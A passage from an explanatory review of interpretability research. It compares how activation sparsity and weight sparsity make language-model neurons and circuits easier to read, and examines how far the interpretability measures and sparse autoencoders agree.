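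The interpretability tests used the model with 8,192 neurons per layer and at most 8 active for each token. A language model (GPT-4o-mini) described each of 100 neurons based on the texts that activated it most. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. Ten of the 20 texts did, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Average accuracy |
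|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Increasing the width from 256 to 8,192 neurons without limiting activity improved the score by 0.10, and limiting activity at the larger width added another 0.20. This comparison at equal width is the clearest evidence that activation sparsity can make single neurons in a language model easier to interpret.

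The researchers also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand, looking at weaker activations as well as the strongest. All 20 seemed to respond to a recognisable concept, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. A sample this small doesn't rule out exceptions. If one neuron in seven were polysemantic, a random sample of 20 would have about a 5% chance of containing none.

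The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. Across all 35 models, the researchers fitted the loss with

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per input dimension and K is the number that may be active. By this formula, reducing the limit from 64 active neurons to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. Very wide and sparse layers also waste neurons. In the widest layers with a limit of 8, 22.9% of neurons were dead, compared with 3.5% in the model chosen for the tests.

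The model's circuits, the sets of neurons responsible for particular predictions, were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Setting all but 11 neurons to zero preserved 95% of that probability. Setting only those 11 to zero reduced it to 20% of its original value. For 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

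Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. A network can therefore approximate the same computation with either readable neurons or heavily mixed ones. This fits the idea that superposition lets a small layer imitate a larger, sparser one.

### Removing most of the weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the connections sparse instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Training could change which weights stayed nonzero, whereas Jermyn and colleagues had fixed their connections at random in advance. Gao and colleagues also allowed only a quarter of activations to be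 nonzero, so their results don't completely isolate the effect of weight sparsity.

Researchers compared a weight-sparse model with a dense one on 20 small tasks they wrote, such as deciding whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. At equal training loss, the weight-sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Removing only a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task.

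The circuit for quotation marks had 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detected either kind of mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head copied the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determined the closing mark. The circuit's four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit used only 9.

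Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description. However, the researchers had hand-picked the circuits for their apparent simplicity.

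Individual units improved less consistently than circuits did. When Gao and colleagues checked units from the quotation-mark circuit across the whole training distribution, some but not all were monosemantic. For more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also did other things, although much less than in dense models. Some units also carried information in how strongly they activated. In the nesting circuit, for example, a unit's activation was higher for more deeply nested lists.

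Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, wider models had lower loss and smaller circuits. However, Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models.

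A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and in a sparse model trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. This supports the claim that connections become interpretable, but a neuron can have several interpretable connections to unrelated things, as would the neuron mentioned earlier that receives input from both a snout detector and a wheel detector.

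### Which conditions go with alignment

The experiments differ too much for a strict ranking, but their main conditions can be set side by side.

| Experiment | What was sparse | What became readable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty in narrow toy networks (Elhage and colleagues) | Activations | Single neurons, with some features left out | Higher loss |
| Negative biases in wide toy networks (*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*) | Activations | A neuron for nearly every feature | No higher loss, but more neurons |
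| One active neuron (Bricken and colleagues) | Activations | Neurons still polysemantic | No figures |
| Mixture of experts | Routing | Units reportedly still polysemantic | Not comparable |
| Top-k on layer outputs (Takahashi and colleagues) | Activations | More selective units | Higher perplexity, lower accuracy on some tests |
| Top-k on feedforward neurons (Korznikov and colleagues) | Activations | Single neurons and circuits | Eight times the neurons for the same loss |
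| Weight-sparse transformers (Gao and colleagues) | Weights, and activations mildly | Circuits and some units | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

Width matters in both of the clearest successes with single neurons. The toy networks had two neurons per feature, and the top-k model had 8,192 neurons in each layer for stories written in simple language. Nobody knows how many features those stories contain, but there are surely fewer than in general web text. Width was not enough by itself, since the dense model of the same width scored only 0.667. Korznikov and colleagues tested interpretability in only one sparse configuration, so we don't know how well top-k would work in a narrow layer.

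A limit of 8 active neurons out of 8,192 also means that an average neuron can fire on at most about one token in a thousand. The ordinary T5 model described earlier, which was sparse without intervention, had 3.0% of its neurons active, about 30 times the share allowed here. A neuron that fires on 3% of tokens can respond to dozens of rare features. At one token in a thousand, it may be able to respond to only one moderately common concept, though it could still respond to many features that are each much rarer.

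The top-k results also weaken the claim that cross-entropy prevents alignment. Korznikov and colleagues trained a language model to predict the next token, yet most of its neurons seemed to have recognisable meanings. This may differ from the experiments with one active neuron because eight neurons can represent different aspects of a token. One can represent a loud noise while the others represent the grammar and the characters, whereas a single neuron would have to represent the whole combination. Without figures from Bricken and colleagues, however, it is hard to tell how much the two results conflict.

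Weight sparsity affects circuits more directly than it affects neurons. It limits how many other units each neuron connects to, but those units can be unrelated to each other. It may still indirectly help neurons align with features. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights made residual stream activity sparser, and that weight-sparse models could have more active units before their features became polysemantic.

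### How far the measures agree

The test that Korznikov and colleagues used can give a high score to a polysemantic neuron. It selects active examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron responds, so weaker responses rarely appear. Suppose 9 of 10 active examples contain one feature, the other contains an unrelated one, and the description mentions only the first feature. Classifying by that description would get those 9 active examples and all 10 silent ones right, for a score of 0.95.

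By the same arithmetic, if the descriptions never mistook a silent example for an active one, the average score of 0.866 would mean that they covered 73% of active examples. The dense model of the same width would be at 33%, and the one with the same loss at 21%. This is a large improvement, but many neurons could still have more than one meaning, or the descriptions could miss part of a single meaning. The sparse autoencoders with largely random parts described earlier scored about the same in a similar test.

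Small circuits can also occur without monosemantic neurons. Arora and colleagues found that a circuit on the order of 100 neurons could control verb agreement in an ordinary language model. The circuits in the top-k model were smaller, with a median of 12 neurons, but that model was tiny and each circuit explained a single prediction. In both models, a neuron that matters for one prediction may have unrelated roles in others.

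The top-k model can also be used to test sparse autoencoders, because each neuron adds a known vector to the layer's output. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on one layer's outputs, with the correct number of units and sparsity. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's vector and the closest autoencoder direction was only 0.465. Random directions would give about 0.24. A *transcoder*, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

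An autoencoder can therefore miss the neurons' directions even in a layer whose neurons are mostly easy to describe. In the one-layer language model, where 92% of autoencoder directions were spread over many neurons, some of the apparent mixing may have come from the autoencoder rather than the network. The comparison is loose, because that autoencoder used the neurons' activations, not the layer's output.
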